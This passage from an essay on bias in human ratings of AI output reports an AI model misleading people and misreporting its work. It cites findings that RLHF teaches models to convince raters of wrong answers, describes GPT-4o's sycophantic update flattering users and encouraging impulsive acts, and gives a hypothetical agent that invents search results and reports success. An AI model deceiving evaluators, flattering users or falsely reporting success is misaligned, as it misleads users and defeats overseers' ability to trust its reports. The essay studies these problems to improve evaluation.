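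In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. To estimate the true error rates, they carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The paid raters missed some factual errors, and missed more when the text sounded authoritative. They also reported more factual errors in the unsure texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the unsure ones.

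More assertive texts also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, but people may also hear more authority in a better answer. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness. The comparison included only one such model, so the difference could have other causes.

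The models in that study are now old, but later work points to the same danger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers under time pressure, before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing people it was right but no better at the tasks, so they accepted more wrong answers.

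None of this shows that perceived mind is involved. Hosking and colleagues expected raters to trust complex language more because they would think an intelligent, knowledgeable writer had produced it, but complexity did not significantly affect how many factual errors raters reported. Acting like a person, another error on their list, would have been more relevant, but it was too rare to include in the experiment on tone. Earlier research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues is more directly relevant, since it found that people thought humanlike systems were more accurate.

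### What users liked about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made several other changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model's agreeableness in check. The company noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

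The tests before release missed the problem, partly because some relied on the same kind of approval. In a trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for excessive agreeableness.

The case has the same structure as the example about humanlike cues, with agreeableness in place of m. If users approve of agreement as well as quality, training can increase agreement while reducing quality. But the case is not evidence about mind attribution, because people can enjoy praise without thinking about whether the program has a mind, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that users who saw more mind in the model rated it higher.

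### Blaming the model for a broken tool

Evaluators of AI agents can also make the opposite mistake and rate a model too low. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 test runs, and a broken search tool caused eight of those failures. An evaluator who counts every failure against the model reports a failure rate of 20%, though the model caused failures in only 12% of runs.

Seeing a mind in an agent could make evaluators more likely to blame it for failures caused by its tools, because an agent that explains its plans in the first person is an obvious one to blame. Evaluators may also look no further than the failed task because, as Hidalgo and colleagues found, people judge machines largely by outcomes. But nobody seems to have tested whether people who see more mind in an agent blame it for more of these failures.

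The error matters most when models are tested under different conditions. If the tool was broken for every model, their ranking may still be roughly right. But if engineers repaired it before testing a second model, that model could score eight points higher even if it was no better.

Misplaced blame can also teach the model the wrong behavior. If developers train it on those eight failures, it may learn to avoid the search tool even after engineers repair the tool.

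However, evaluators shouldn't automatically excuse the model when a tool breaks. A good agent would notice that the search had returned nothing and tell the user. If the model invented search results and reported success in three of the eight runs, those three are the model's failures too, and its own failure rate is 15%.

### What nobody has tested

For perceived mind to distort comparisons between AI answers, several things must happen. People must see more of a mind behind one answer than the other. They must prefer that answer partly for that reason, not only because it sounds warmer or more confident. The reward model must then learn this preference, and training on it must make the AI more humanlike.

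Researchers have tested only parts of this chain. A chatbot's manner affects how humanlike people think it is, but the four models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested behaved much alike, so two competing answers may often seem about equally humanlike. Colombatto and colleagues found a link between perceived intelligence and taking ChatGPT's advice, which is suggestive, but taking advice differs from rating an answer. No one has tested whether perceiving a mind biases ratings, or how such a bias would affect training.

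A simple experiment could measure how humanlike cues affect ratings. Researchers would write two versions of each answer with the same information, one plain and one humanlike, and ask people to choose the better one. If β were 0.8, as in the invented example, people would choose the humanlike version 69% of the time. In some pairs, the humanlike version should also contain a factual error, to show whether people just like its style or overlook mistakes because of it.

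Researchers could test whether perceived mind explains the effect by asking other participants to rate how much agency and experience each version suggests. They could then compare versions that are equally warm but differ in how much mind they suggest. For example, "That sounds painful" and "It hurts me to hear that" are both sympathetic, but the AI claims to feel something only in the second.

Telling raters that the model has a mind would be a poor way to test for bias when they compare two of its answers. The description would apply to both answers, so its effect could cancel out even if it changed how people rated each one on its own. It could still be useful in an experiment on absolute ratings or on blame for broken tools.

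### How to reduce the distortion

The right remedy depends on where the distortion comes from. Hiding labels helps when people compare AI work with human work, because raters can't penalise an answer for a label they don't see, but they can still guess who made it. In Wu and Holmes' first study, 99 people heard unlabelled music, all by human composers, and were less likely to imagine a story for pieces they suspected a computer had composed. Hiding labels also doesn't remove the effect of a confident or humanlike manner, because that manner is part of the answer itself.

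Using separate raters can help. People who did not take part in a conversation have less reason to be polite about it, and people who check facts without giving an overall score are under less pressure to make their checks agree with a score. But separation is not enough by itself. The error-checkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment still missed more errors in authoritative texts, even though they did not give the quality ratings.

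Checking whether answers are correct deals with the most harmful part of the problem. A developer can have specialists compare an answer with reliable sources, or run code to see whether it works, and then withhold the reward from wrong answers even if people like them. This is slower and more expensive than asking people which answer they prefer, and it doesn't work for questions without a correct answer, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder.

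For those questions, developers could try to make the answers more alike in manner before anyone compares them. If both answers have the same amount of humanlike cues, mA − mB is zero and β no longer matters. Cheng and colleagues' work on making systems sound less human suggests that this would be difficult, and rewriting an answer could also change its quality. It would also be the wrong approach when the developer wants to measure manner itself.

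For agents, evaluators could replace the single score with a form that assesses behaviour, instructions, tools and supervision separately, as a good incident report does, because more than one can be at fault. In the three runs with invented search results, the evaluator would refer the broken tool to the engineers who maintain it and the false report to the people who train the model.
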